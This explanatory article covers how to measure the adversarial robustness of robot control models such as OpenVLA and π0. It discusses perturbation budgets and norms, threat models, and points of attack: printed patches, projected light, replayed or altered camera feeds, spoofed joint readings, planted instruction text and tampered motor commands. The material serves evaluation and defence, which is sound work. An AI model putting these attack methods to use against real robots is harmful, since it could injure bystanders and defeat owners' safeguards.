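# Measuring the adversarial robustness of robot control models

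## Robot policies, perturbations and budgets

A robot control model, which roboticists call a policy, maps a robot's observations to its next actions. The policy's adversarial robustness is its ability to keep the robot moving correctly when somebody deliberately alters the policy's inputs. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which engineers make by taking a model that has already learned from images and text on the web and training it further on recordings of robots at work. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs numbers that move a robot arm.

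Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks can misread an image after a change too slight for a person to notice. Robot policies share this weakness. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) placed a small coloured patch in the camera's view of simulated robots and, in the worst case, reduced the task completion rate to zero. Measuring a policy's robustness, rather than just demonstrating an attack, requires the tester to fix what the attacker may change, by how much, and what counts as failure.

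### One control step

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open policy with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes, which Wang and colleagues used as their target. At each step it receives one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and the instruction. With three colour values per pixel, the image amounts to 150,528 numbers. Two image encoders turn it into vectors, a small network converts the vectors into a form that a language model can take in, and the language model outputs seven tokens. A token is ordinarily a piece of a word. Here each one stands for a number, and together they make up an action:

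$$a = (x,\ y,\ z,\ \alpha,\ \beta,\ \gamma,\ g)$$

The first three numbers shift the robot's hand along three axes, relative to its current position. The next three rotate it, and the last opens or closes the gripper. The robot's controller then computes motor commands from the action, the motors move the arm, and the camera takes a new picture showing the arm, and perhaps the cup, in a new position. OpenVLA runs about six of these cycles a second on a consumer graphics card.

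OpenVLA keeps no record of earlier frames. Its only inputs at each step are the current image and the instruction (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025). An error at one step can therefore affect the next only through where it leaves the arm and the objects.

The seven-number action is a convention. According to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), the Open X-Embodiment project pooled data from many kinds of robot by converting it all to one format with a single camera view, an instruction and a seven-number action. Some robots need more inputs and outputs. The simulated robot in *RoboQuest* (2026) has a mobile base and a movable torso, so its policy takes three camera views and outputs twelve numbers per action.

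### Bins and flows

Policies compute those numbers in different ways, and the difference matters for testing. OpenVLA divides each dimension of the action into 256 equal bins. The bins span the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training actions, so that a few extreme movements do not widen them. The language model scores all 256 bins for each dimension, and the highest-scoring bin determines the number. Each action is therefore a sequence of seven classifications, so methods for attacking image classifiers carry over with little change. A perturbation that shifts the scores without changing the highest-scoring bin in any dimension has no effect on the arm.

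Flow-matching policies have no bins. The best-known is π0, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, built at the company Physical Intelligence. Its input is two or three images, the instruction and the angles of the robot's joints. Its output is a chunk, a sequence of 50 future actions produced together. Generation begins with random noise in the shape of such a sequence. The network predicts a direction leading from the noise towards a plausible sequence of actions, the program moves a tenth of the way, and the network predicts again from there:

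$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Here *o* is the observation, *v* is the predicted direction, and τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished actions) in ten steps. Newer policies use different numbers. For example, *ScaleVLA* (2026) takes four steps. On LIBERO, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks, it outputs chunks of 16 actions and executes eight of them before taking a new observation.

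Flow-matching policies such as π0 generate actions from random noise, so the same image can yield different actions on two runs. Comparing a clean output with a perturbed one is of little use unless both start from the same noise or the tester averages over many draws. π0 also outputs actions in chunks. On most of its robots it executes 25 actions, or half a second of movement, before it takes in a new image, so one corrupted image affects that whole half-second. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025), which does not use flow matching, also outputs chunks, made of binned tokens with seven tokens per action.

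### The budgeted attack

A perturbation is any change to a policy's input, to its output or to the scene in front of the camera. It is adversarial if someone chose it for the damage it does. Chosen changes can do far more damage than random ones. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Chosen changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

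The standard explanation, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is that many small changes add up. If a model multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and sums the results, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction that increases the sum raises it by ε·*m*·*n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. Random changes would mostly cancel out. For an image the size of OpenVLA's, a change of 8/255 per colour value, about 3% of the brightness range, can shift the sum by about 4,700 times *m*. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same effect to occur.

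An attacker with no limits could black out the picture, and no policy could be expected to cope. So the tester sets a perturbation budget, and the attack becomes an optimization problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\ H\big(\pi(o+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

The policy π receives the observation *o* plus a perturbation δ, and *H* scores the harm in the policy's output. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the whole perturbation as a single number, and ε is the maximum size allowed. The usual choice for images is the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one colour value. With ε = 8/255, each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

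That still leaves up to 17 settings for each of 150,528 numbers, far too many combinations to try. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the standard test. PGD starts from a random point within the budget. It uses the network's internals to compute which way to change each pixel to raise the harm score, moves every pixel a small step that way, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats. With the same network and budget, a better search causes more errors. One of the paper's hardened classifiers labelled 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 56.1% after a single large step, 50.0% after seven small steps and 45.8% after twenty.

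PGD can therefore establish only a lower bound on how vulnerable a policy is. It also needs a differentiable harm score, which physical outcomes such as a broken glass don't provide. Attackers of robot policies instead maximize a proxy, such as the distance between the perturbed action and the correct one, and the tester must check separately what the robot then does.

### Where the small ε came from

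The practice of testing with changes of a few brightness levels comes from image classification. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a label they had chosen. For every network and sample they tried, they found such a change that was hard to see. They had reasonably expected that a change too small to see would not affect the label, since it does not alter what the picture shows. In their best-known example, the classifier labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

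Goodfellow and colleagues then based the limit on the precision of digital images. An ordinary digital image stores 8 bits per colour value and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to differences smaller than that. For photographs, they used ε = 0.007, which matched the smallest bit of the image encoding. For handwritten digits, they used 0.25. Those images are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them easily after a change of that size. Even in this early work, the right ε depended on how much an image could change before its correct label did.

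Later work kept both ideas but did not always separate them. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes ε as small enough to be undetectable. Mądry and colleagues wanted a set of changes that captured "perceptual similarity", and limited changes to 8 of 255 levels for small colour photographs and 0.3 of the full range for digits. They also pointed out that the exercise stops making sense when an attacker may change each pixel by more than half the range, because the attacker can then turn any picture uniformly grey.

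In 2018 some of the people who had started this line of work objected to how others were interpreting it. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) explained that the limit ε lets a tester reuse the original picture's label for an altered picture instead of paying a person to label it. For that purpose, ε should be as large as possible without changing the correct label, and the alteration does not need to be invisible. He called the exercise a toy game that is useful for basic research but does not model real security.

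Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined the security scenarios that researchers had used to justify small perturbations and found most of them implausible. For example, an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change under these norms.

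In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) partially defended testing with norm-limited changes. They granted that a model that resists these changes may not resist realistic ones, but thought that a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. This inference holds when a realistic attacker can make at least the changes tested. It is less secure for a robot than for an image uploaded to a website, because a person holding a sticker cannot set 150,528 colour values one by one.

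### What changes when the output is a movement

An attack can change a robot's action by a little or a lot, so the tester has to measure how far the action moved, ideally in physical units. Wang and colleagues point out that when an attack pushes one of OpenVLA's output values into the neighbouring bin, the action changes by only about 0.007, or one 256th of its allowed range, with minimal effect on what the robot does. A classification metric would count that change as the same error as a jump from one end of the range to the other. The policy's action on the clean image is also a weaker reference than a clean prediction is in image classification, because it is one good action among many, and an arm that takes a different route may still reach its target.

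Unlike a classifier, which processes each image separately, a robot has to act from wherever its last action left it. An error may therefore grow over time, or the next frame may reveal it and the policy may correct it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some fairly well-behaved control problems, the error of a policy that imitates an expert grows exponentially with the number of steps. In its experiments, executing actions in chunks reduced this growth. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked errors after they had entered chunked policies. Errors clearly died away in few states. Where the measurement was conclusive, growth was common, though it levelled off over longer stretches.

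Training can help a policy recover from mistakes. Black and colleagues mixed lower-quality demonstrations into π0's data because flawless ones contain few mistakes, so a model trained only on them learns little about recovering.

These results concern ordinary errors, whereas an attacker who perturbs every frame adds a new error each time. They still show why scoring single predictions can overstate or understate an error's effect. A large deviation in one frame may disappear within a second, while small deviations that always point the same way may add up and carry the robot's hand past the table's edge. Distinguishing these cases requires a closed-loop test, in which each action changes the next image.

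The last difference is in the consequences of a mistake. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) stresses that failures of machines acting in the world can lead directly to physical harm. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) adds that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which its plan cannot continue. A failure rate counts an arm that stops short of a cup the same as an arm that hits a bystander. Speed limits, collision monitors and a person with a stop button may also protect the bystander, so the system-level effect (what the whole machine does) can be milder than the policy's output suggests.

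### The parts of a robustness claim

Carlini and colleagues ask that a claim of robustness be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. "This policy is robust to adversarial attack" is not falsifiable, because anyone defending it can say that a successful attack was not the kind they meant. A falsifiable claim specifies the attacker, budget, outcome, attack method, test setting and number of trials.

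Papers that report successful attacks need to include the same parts. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026), a well-specified example, tests a patch against π0 and its successor π0.5.

| Part | What to state | In Tae and Lee's test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | What they want, know and can change | Wants any task failure; has the policy's weights while designing the patch; cannot alter the policy or adjust the patch later |
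| Budget | How large the change may be | One patch 32 pixels across, about 2% of the wrist camera's image, with any colours inside it |
| Outcome | What counts as success or harm | Failure on tasks that the policy completes without the patch |
| Attack | How the tester searched for the change | A gradient search aimed at the flow-matching process |
| Setting | Where the test took place | Four LIBERO task suites in simulation, with the patch pasted into the camera image |
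| Trials | How often the tester repeated it | Three random seeds |

The attack success rate on π0 averaged 99.8%. This figure may mean something else if one row changes. If the outcome had been defined as failure across all tasks, the count would have included tasks that the policy fails even without an attack. The setting also matters, because the attacker in the first row would stick a real patch on the gripper, whereas the test pasted pixels into an image.

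Showing that a policy is robust takes more evidence than showing that it is vulnerable, because one working patch proves vulnerability, while a thousand failed patches may only mean that the tester searched badly. Tae and Lee chose their targets partly because an earlier benchmark had found π0 notably resistant to simpler attacks.

The number of trials also limits the claim. If a robot completes its task in all 20 attacked trials, its true failure rate could still be nearly 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. If those trials used random disturbances instead of adversarially chosen ones, they provide very little evidence about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have about one chance in a thousand of catching a failure.

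## Deciding who the attacker is and what they can change

The right perturbation budget depends on who the attacker is assumed to be. A visitor to a warehouse can leave a sticker on a shelf, so the natural limit on that attack is the size of the sticker. A technician who can reach the camera cable can change every pixel in the image by any amount. Security engineers describe the assumed attacker in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. If a tester chooses the budget first and then looks for an attacker to match it, the test may measure robustness against an attacker who does not exist.

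Gilmer and colleagues list the questions to answer when defining a threat model, including what the attacker's goal is. An untargeted attack on a robot succeeds if it causes any error, such as a dropped cup, while a targeted attack has to cause a particular one, such as swinging the arm towards a person.

The tester also has to decide what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has access to the policy's internals, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only observe how it behaves. Anyone can download OpenVLA, so white-box access is realistic for a robot that runs it unchanged. An attacker with the weights can search for an adversarial pattern at home and bring it to the robot as a finished sticker. An attacker without them may have to test each pattern on the robot itself, probably in view of the staff.

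Results also depend on whether the attacker or the robot's owner acts first. Most tests fix the policy and let the attacker adapt to it. An attacker who has to commit first is much weaker, because the owner can photograph a printed patch once it is on the wall and retrain the policy against it.

### Six points of entry

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) traces how untrusted data reaches a ground robot that gets its plans from a language model in the cloud. It assumes that attackers start without privileged access to the system's software. The robot in the paper does not run a VLA, but a robot that does has most of the same points of entry.

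The scene is the easiest thing for an attacker to reach. Anyone who can enter the room, or get a parcel carried into it, can put a printed pattern in front of the camera or move things around. The pattern is limited by its size, where it can go and which colours a printer can reproduce, but it does not have to be faint. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* notes that attackers rarely have pixel-level access to a whole image, but may be able to alter part of an object, with less need for subtlety. A natural budget therefore limits the pattern's area and position and leaves its colours free, as in Tae and Lee's patch test. For moved objects, the budget would list which objects may move and how far.

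Light and sound can reach the sensors from further away. An attacker with a projector needs a line of sight to the scene or the lens, and one with a loudspeaker has to be within range of the microphone. Nagaraja and colleagues put projected light in the same class as stickers, because both work through the environment. A projector can only add light, so it can brighten a dark tabletop but cannot darken a white one. Limits on brightness, area and distance therefore describe it better than a budget that lets every colour value rise or fall by the same amount. For sound, the limits are loudness and what bystanders will notice. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment with voice commands that devices recognized but people could not understand. Jamming, which Li and colleagues list alongside sensor spoofing, does not need to be disguised in this way, because its aim is to stop a sensor from working.

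The digital video feed begins where the camera turns light into numbers. To alter it, an attacker needs access to the network that carries the video, hardware inserted between the camera and the computer, or control of the computer. According to Nagaraja and colleagues, inserting hardware requires sustained physical access to the robot but no software privileges. Li and colleagues describe such an attack, which intercepts the camera's data before the operating system processes it. The attacker can make the feed show anything, as long as it keeps the right format and frame rate and passes any checks.

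An attacker can change the written instruction as a user, by altering a message on its way to the robot, or by planting text in a document or web service that the system consults. Text in the scene, such as a sign, may also act as an instruction. A natural budget for these attacks limits the number of changed words or requires that the sentence still read like an ordinary request, since brightness levels don't apply to text. A user with full authority over the robot needs no adversarial wording and can ask directly for the harmful movement. The test is then whether anything between the request and the motors blocks it. In the system that Nagaraja and colleagues modelled, nothing independently checked the meaning of a request before the command went out.

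An attacker can also falsify the robot's reported state if the policy reads it. π0 takes in joint angles, for example, while OpenVLA does not. The attacker needs access to the robot's internal wiring or to the link that carries its measurements. In Nagaraja and colleagues' design, that link is wireless, so somebody on the same network could reach it. Limits on the false readings are naturally set in degrees and metres. A false joint angle has to stay within the joint's range, change no faster than the joint can turn, and roughly agree with what the camera shows, or a simple plausibility check will catch it.

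Finally, an attacker may change the command after the policy has produced it. In the same design, commands cross the same wireless link in the other direction. The attacker then doesn't need to fool the policy, so its robustness offers no protection. The attacker is limited to the speeds and forces that the robot's low-level controller permits. The defences are those limits and message authentication. Tests that perturb a policy's output are still useful for measuring how well the rest of the control loop absorbs errors, but they do not measure whether the model resists attack.

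### What it takes to change every pixel

Robot studies inherited from image classification a budget that lets the attacker shift every colour value in the picture by a few levels. This budget fits only an attacker who can alter the picture after the camera has digitized it, because only that attacker can set each pixel independently. A sticker covers only part of the picture. A film over the lens covers all of it, but it tints and blurs broad areas, so it cannot control individual pixels.

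An attacker who controls the camera feed in software can change a colour value by 200 as easily as by 8. They could also replay a recording of an empty table, paste in a second cup or erase a bystander. Limiting this attacker to changes of 8/255 therefore has to be justified by something other than their access to the feed.

Digital attacks are common in research, partly because they are easy to run. Of the 29 adversarial attacks on machine vision that Li and colleagues tabulate, 15 count as digital. Two of those use patches, which an attacker could in principle print, so the label "digital" alone doesn't show what access an attacker would need.

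### Five sets of rules

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit to a model. The robot examples in the last column are illustrations added here.

| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Robot counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found | Faint noise on the live feed |
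| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or filmed off a screen | A feed with strange colours that still shows the same cup and table |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets past both a face-recognition camera and guards | Yesterday's footage, replayed |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries a required payload | Spam that still delivers its advertisement | Any wording that still asks for one particular movement |
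| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone with a fake face | Any pattern shown to an unattended robot |

The attacker can choose the input in every row except the top two, where they have to work with whatever input occurs. Robot tests often overlook this choice. An attacker who can wait until the arm is holding a knife has an advantage that a pixel budget doesn't measure.

Gilmer and colleagues found that more than fifty papers on defences shared one set of rules, in which the attacker receives a random example and may change it within a small norm. The top row of the table is the nearest match, and they could find no real product or service whose attackers had to meet that row's condition. The papers' own examples did not provide one. One paper proposed that a forger could alter a cheque so that a neural network reads a larger amount, but a bank teller who looked at the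 picture would reverse the payment sooner than with an ordinary forgery. Another proposed an altered licence plate that cameras misread, but a clear spray or fake mud would also work.

They also pointed out that an attacker may not need to change anything. In what they call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for the model to get one wrong. If a robot policy tends to drop transparent cups, the attacker can put one on the table. A defence that causes the policy to make more mistakes in ordinary scenes helps this attacker, even if it improves the score against small perturbations.

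Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed on this point. He thought the share of random inputs that a model gets wrong is a poor guide to security, because an attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. A gradient search produces such errors on demand, whereas an attacker would have to discover an error like the one with the transparent cup.

This criticism applies only partly to robot studies that use patches, since a person can print a patch and carry it into a room. It applies more strongly to studies that perturb the whole frame without saying how the attacker gained access to the camera feed.

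### Who is watching the feed

Limiting the attacker to small changes is easier to justify if someone is watching. An operator who sees the same video as the policy may notice a replaced picture but miss a faint alteration. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone discovers it. Investigators who replay the recording after an accident will see a scene that looks normal. Software may also monitor the video and can detect statistical traces that people cannot see, so an attack that one misses may be caught by the other.

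This argument supports a limit on what the watcher notices, which ε only crudely approximates. An operator might also miss a replayed recording or a cup digitally moved ten centimetres to the left, though either could change some pixels by a hundred levels or more. The operator can see the robot too, and an arm that suddenly sweeps across the table reveals that something is wrong, however faint the noise in the picture. Faint noise seems best suited to an attacker who wants failures that look accidental, such as one missed grasp in ten. Gilmer and colleagues note that detection depends on the observer's time and motivation, so a paper that appeals to stealth should say who watches, what they see and how long they have.

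Another argument for small-perturbation tests does not assume an attacker. If no change within ε can disturb a policy, then camera noise or compression errors of that size cannot disturb it either. That guarantee would be useful to an engineer, and Gilmer and colleagues agree that errors found by an optimizer are still worth removing. However, the guarantee does not cover changes larger than ε, and glare or a bumped camera can change pixels by far more. A successful attack is also weak evidence about everyday failures, since random noise of the same size does far less damage.

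### Security, reliability and science

Papers often use "robustness" for three different claims. The evidence for one may be nearly worthless for another.

A security claim is a claim that an attacker with specified access cannot cause a specified harm. Supporting it requires searching for the worst case among everything that access allows, including attacks that bypass the model, such as sending commands directly to the motors.

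Reliability is about the conditions a robot is likely to meet. Gao and colleagues use "robustness" in this sense, to mean maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes. They treat safety separately, as keeping risks within stated limits. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls reliability of this kind natural or non-adversarial robustness and links it to shifts in the data a model receives. The right evidence for reliability is a failure rate over a representative sample of scenes, lighting and wear.

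The goal of scientific work is to learn how the model behaves and why. An experimenter might want to know whether a flow-matching policy reacts to perturbations differently from one that sorts actions into bins. They can use any controlled perturbation, even one an attacker couldn't produce, as long as they apply it equally to both policies.

Security and reliability can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that hardening a policy raises its success rate under attack by Δ_attack but lowers its ordinary success rate by Δ_clean, and that an attacker is present in a share *p* of all runs. If every failure costs the same, hardening is worthwhile only when

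$$p\,\Delta_{\text{attack}} > (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{clean}}$$

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow that applies this reasoning to three image classifiers, one undefended and two hardened. One hardened classifier beat the undefended one only if attackers using the tested kind of perturbation were present at least 7.1% of the time, and the other was never the best choice. Few robot owners expect an attacker in one run out of fourteen. Owners may still prefer the hardened policy if an attack could injure somebody while an ordinary failure only means a dropped cup, but that choice depends on how severe the harm is as well as on the success rates.

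### Why success rates do not form a ranking

An attack's success rate depends on what the attacker was allowed to do. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can change every colour value in the image slightly. With a 32×32-pixel patch, the attacker can set 3,072 colour values to anything but must leave the rest unchanged. Each budget allows images that the other rules out, so a patch that succeeds in 90% of trials isn't necessarily a stronger method than faint noise that succeeds in 60%. These rates also don't show that a policy tested only with noise is safer than one tested only with patches.

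A model can look robust under one set of rules and fail under another. Mądry and colleagues' hardened classifier for handwritten digits had withstood many attempts to break it within its L∞ budget. Gilmer and colleagues then changed only the background, leaving the digits easy to read, and its accuracy fell to zero. In another attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

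Attack success rates are comparable across two budgets when one budget contains the other and the rest of the test stays the same. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the best attack at 8/255 must do at least as well. If the measured rate is lower at 8/255, the search at that budget did not find the best attack.

Even then, the success rate describes only what happens after the attacker has gained access. A sticker that works 40% of the time may be a bigger risk than noise that works every time, if a thousand visitors could place the sticker but only two technicians can reach the cable to add the noise.

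### What European law asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also separates reliability from security. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults. Adversarial examples come under cybersecurity, along with data and model poisoning. The Act therefore treats what machine-learning papers call adversarial robustness mainly as a cybersecurity matter.

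The article describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, and does not require the change to be small. A sticker, a projected pattern and a replaced video frame all fit this description, so a test that limits pixel changes to 8/255 covers only a small part of the range. The article refers to unauthorized third parties, which seems to leave out an authorized operator who types a harmful instruction. It sets no numerical threshold and calls for measures that suit the circumstances and the risks.

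Article 15 will not apply directly to most robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the products that must meet the AI Act's technical requirements directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 15, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Surgical robots are an exception, because medical devices stay under the AI Act's own requirements. The 2026 regulation also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

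The new machinery requirements will cover high-risk AI that is itself a machine or serves as a safety component in one. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. A control policy that only automates a task is not meant to reduce risk, but it may still qualify if its failure could hurt somebody.

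The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027, according to a government note published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. Two of its points concern tampering. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or over the internet, must not lead to a dangerous situation, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The standard written for these points, EN 50742, is meant to keep unauthorized outside interference from compromising a machine's control functions, especially its safety functions. That wording fits attacks on the video feed, the reported state and the motor commands, which all travel over connections, better than it fits a sticker on a table. Machinery law may not address adversarial examples explicitly until the 2028 requirements apply.

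In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (January 2026), industry groups asked the Commission to delay the tampering rules until 11 December 2027. They argued that the rules were unclear and that the relevant standards would not arrive until late 2026. The amendments the EU adopted in July do not include this delay.

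## Choosing a measure for the size of a perturbation

After choosing an attacker, the tester needs a measure of how much that attacker may change. Image classification has several norms for measuring changes to pixels, while physical attacks need units such as centimetres and decibels. The choice of measure can change which of two perturbations counts as larger.

### Four sizes for one image

Take an image whose colour values run from 0 to 1, and write a perturbation as a list of *n* changes, δ₁ to δₙ, one per colour value. For OpenVLA's image, *n* is 150,528. Four measures are common:

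$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(\delta) = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

L∞ is the size of the largest single change. According to *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), an L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker can change every pixel by the full amount at once. L∞ suits an attacker who edits the digital image and doesn't want any pixel to stand out.

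L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, treated as points in *n*-dimensional space. A limit on L2 applies to the whole image, so a large change in one corner leaves less room for changes elsewhere. Few real attackers face such a limit. L2 is popular mainly because it is convenient for proving robustness.

L0 counts the changed values, regardless of how much each one changes. It is the closest norm to a patch, which *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines as having values anywhere from 0 to 1. A limit on L0 alone would also allow the same number of changed pixels to be scattered across the image, which a sticker cannot produce, so testers usually state a patch's shape and area instead.

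The root mean square (RMS) is the typical size of a change. It suits random disturbances such as camera noise, and it allows comparisons between resolutions. If an image's width and height both double, a uniform change of 8/255 has twice the L2 norm but the same RMS.

Now compare two perturbations of a 224×224 colour image. One changes every colour value by 8/255. The other is a patch 32 pixels square, whose 3,072 colour values change by 0.5 (RMS). Their L2 sizes are

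$$\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 27.7$$

| Measure | Full frame at 8/255 | 32-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.031 | Up to 1.0 |
| L2 | 12.2 | 27.7 |
| RMS over the whole image | 0.031 | 0.071 |
| Pixels changed | 50,176 (100%) | 1,024 (2%) |

The patch is larger than the full-frame change by L∞, L2 and RMS, but the full-frame change alters 49 times as many pixels. Shrinking the patch to 14 by 14 pixels would give it about the same L2 norm as the full-frame change, though the two would still look nothing alike. An L2 limit just high enough to allow the full-frame change also allows an attacker to turn a 7-by-7-pixel block from black to white.

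The measured size of a perturbation depends on the scale of the colour values. Some image encoders take values from −1 to 1, and a perturbation of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.063 on that scale. The size also depends on where the tester adds the perturbation. Shrinking a camera image averages neighbouring pixels, so a fine pattern added to the full-size picture may partly cancel out before the policy receives it.

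A tester can limit both how much each pixel changes and how much of the image changes. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) attacked OpenVLA on the LIBERO tasks with changes of at most 4/255. One version of the attack changed less than a tenth of the image, in the regions to which the policy's vision encoder paid most attention. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of trials without an attack, 90.7% under the full-frame attack and 91.4% under the restricted one. The two attacks have the same L∞ limit and caused about the same failure rate, but the restriction should cut the largest possible L2 from 6.1 to 1.9.

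It may not have done so in practice. The paper's pseudocode first adds random noise to the whole image and restricts only the later updates, so the finished perturbation touches every pixel unless the actual program removes that noise. The noise probably does not explain the failures, because random noise at the same limit left the failure rate at about 25%. Still, this possible mismatch is a good reason for testers to measure the finished perturbation as well as state the limit. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) does this for an attack on models that answer questions about images. Its L∞ values, computed from the stored images, peak at exactly 8/255 in every test condition.

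### What people notice

L∞ is a poor measure of how visible a perturbation is, partly because visibility depends on texture. *VIP* (2025), which also attacked vision-language models, found that changes were easiest to see in uniform regions. A perturbation with the same ε may therefore be obvious on a white tabletop and invisible on a patterned cloth.

Perceptual measures are meant to reflect how different two images look. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small regions, with 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images, with 0 for identical ones. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, the attack at 8/255 had an average SSIM of 0.892 and LPIPS of 0.067. Saving the image again as a high-quality JPEG gave an LPIPS of 0.006. Cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074, so the attack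 was about as large as this small crop when measured by LPIPS. The attack was still visible on close inspection in a minority of images.

Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, required perturbations to look like ordinary damage instead of limiting their norm, so a change could be large. They trained an image generator on clean and damaged traffic signs, then searched the patterns of rust, dirt and peeling paint it could produce for ones that made signs misleading. For a robot, the equivalent might be scratches on a bin or stains on a work surface. The restriction is only as realistic as the generator, and no single number can summarize it.

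### Centimetres and degrees

A budget for a printed patch should specify the patch's side length in centimetres and its distance from the camera, because its size in pixels depends on both. Suppose a 224-pixel-wide image covers a 60-degree field of view. At a distance *d* from the camera, the image spans a width of 2*d* tan 30°, or about 1.15*d*. A patch that is 32 pixels wide in the image is then about 16 cm wide at one metre and 8 cm at half a metre.

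This matters most for a camera on the robot's wrist, which approaches whatever the arm is reaching for. If the 8 cm patch lies on the table and the camera moves from 50 cm to 10 cm away, the patch grows from 2% of the picture to about half of it. A simulation that pastes in a patch of constant size would not reproduce this growth. Constant size is right for a patch stuck to the gripper, which stays at the same distance from the wrist camera.

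Pixel norms exaggerate small shifts of the whole image. For example, turning the same camera by one degree moves the image by about three pixels. Degrees are a better measure of this perturbation.

| Perturbation | Natural unit | What else to state |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | Side length in centimetres | Distance and angle to the camera |
| Projected or laser light | Light power reaching the lens or the scene | Room lighting, exposure settings, distance |
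| Sound or ultrasound | Decibels at the robot | Frequency, distance, background noise |
| Electromagnetic interference | Field strength at the cable | Frequency, distance, shielding |
| Turned camera | Degrees about each axis | Original mounting position |
| Moved object | Centimetres and degrees | Which objects may move |

The conditions in the last column vary while a robot works. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists viewing angle, distance, lighting, obstruction, robot motion and automatic exposure as factors that a physical attack has to withstand. A physical budget should therefore give a range for each, since testing a patch at one angle under one lamp covers only a small part of what is possible with a patch of that size.

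### Attacks on the sensors

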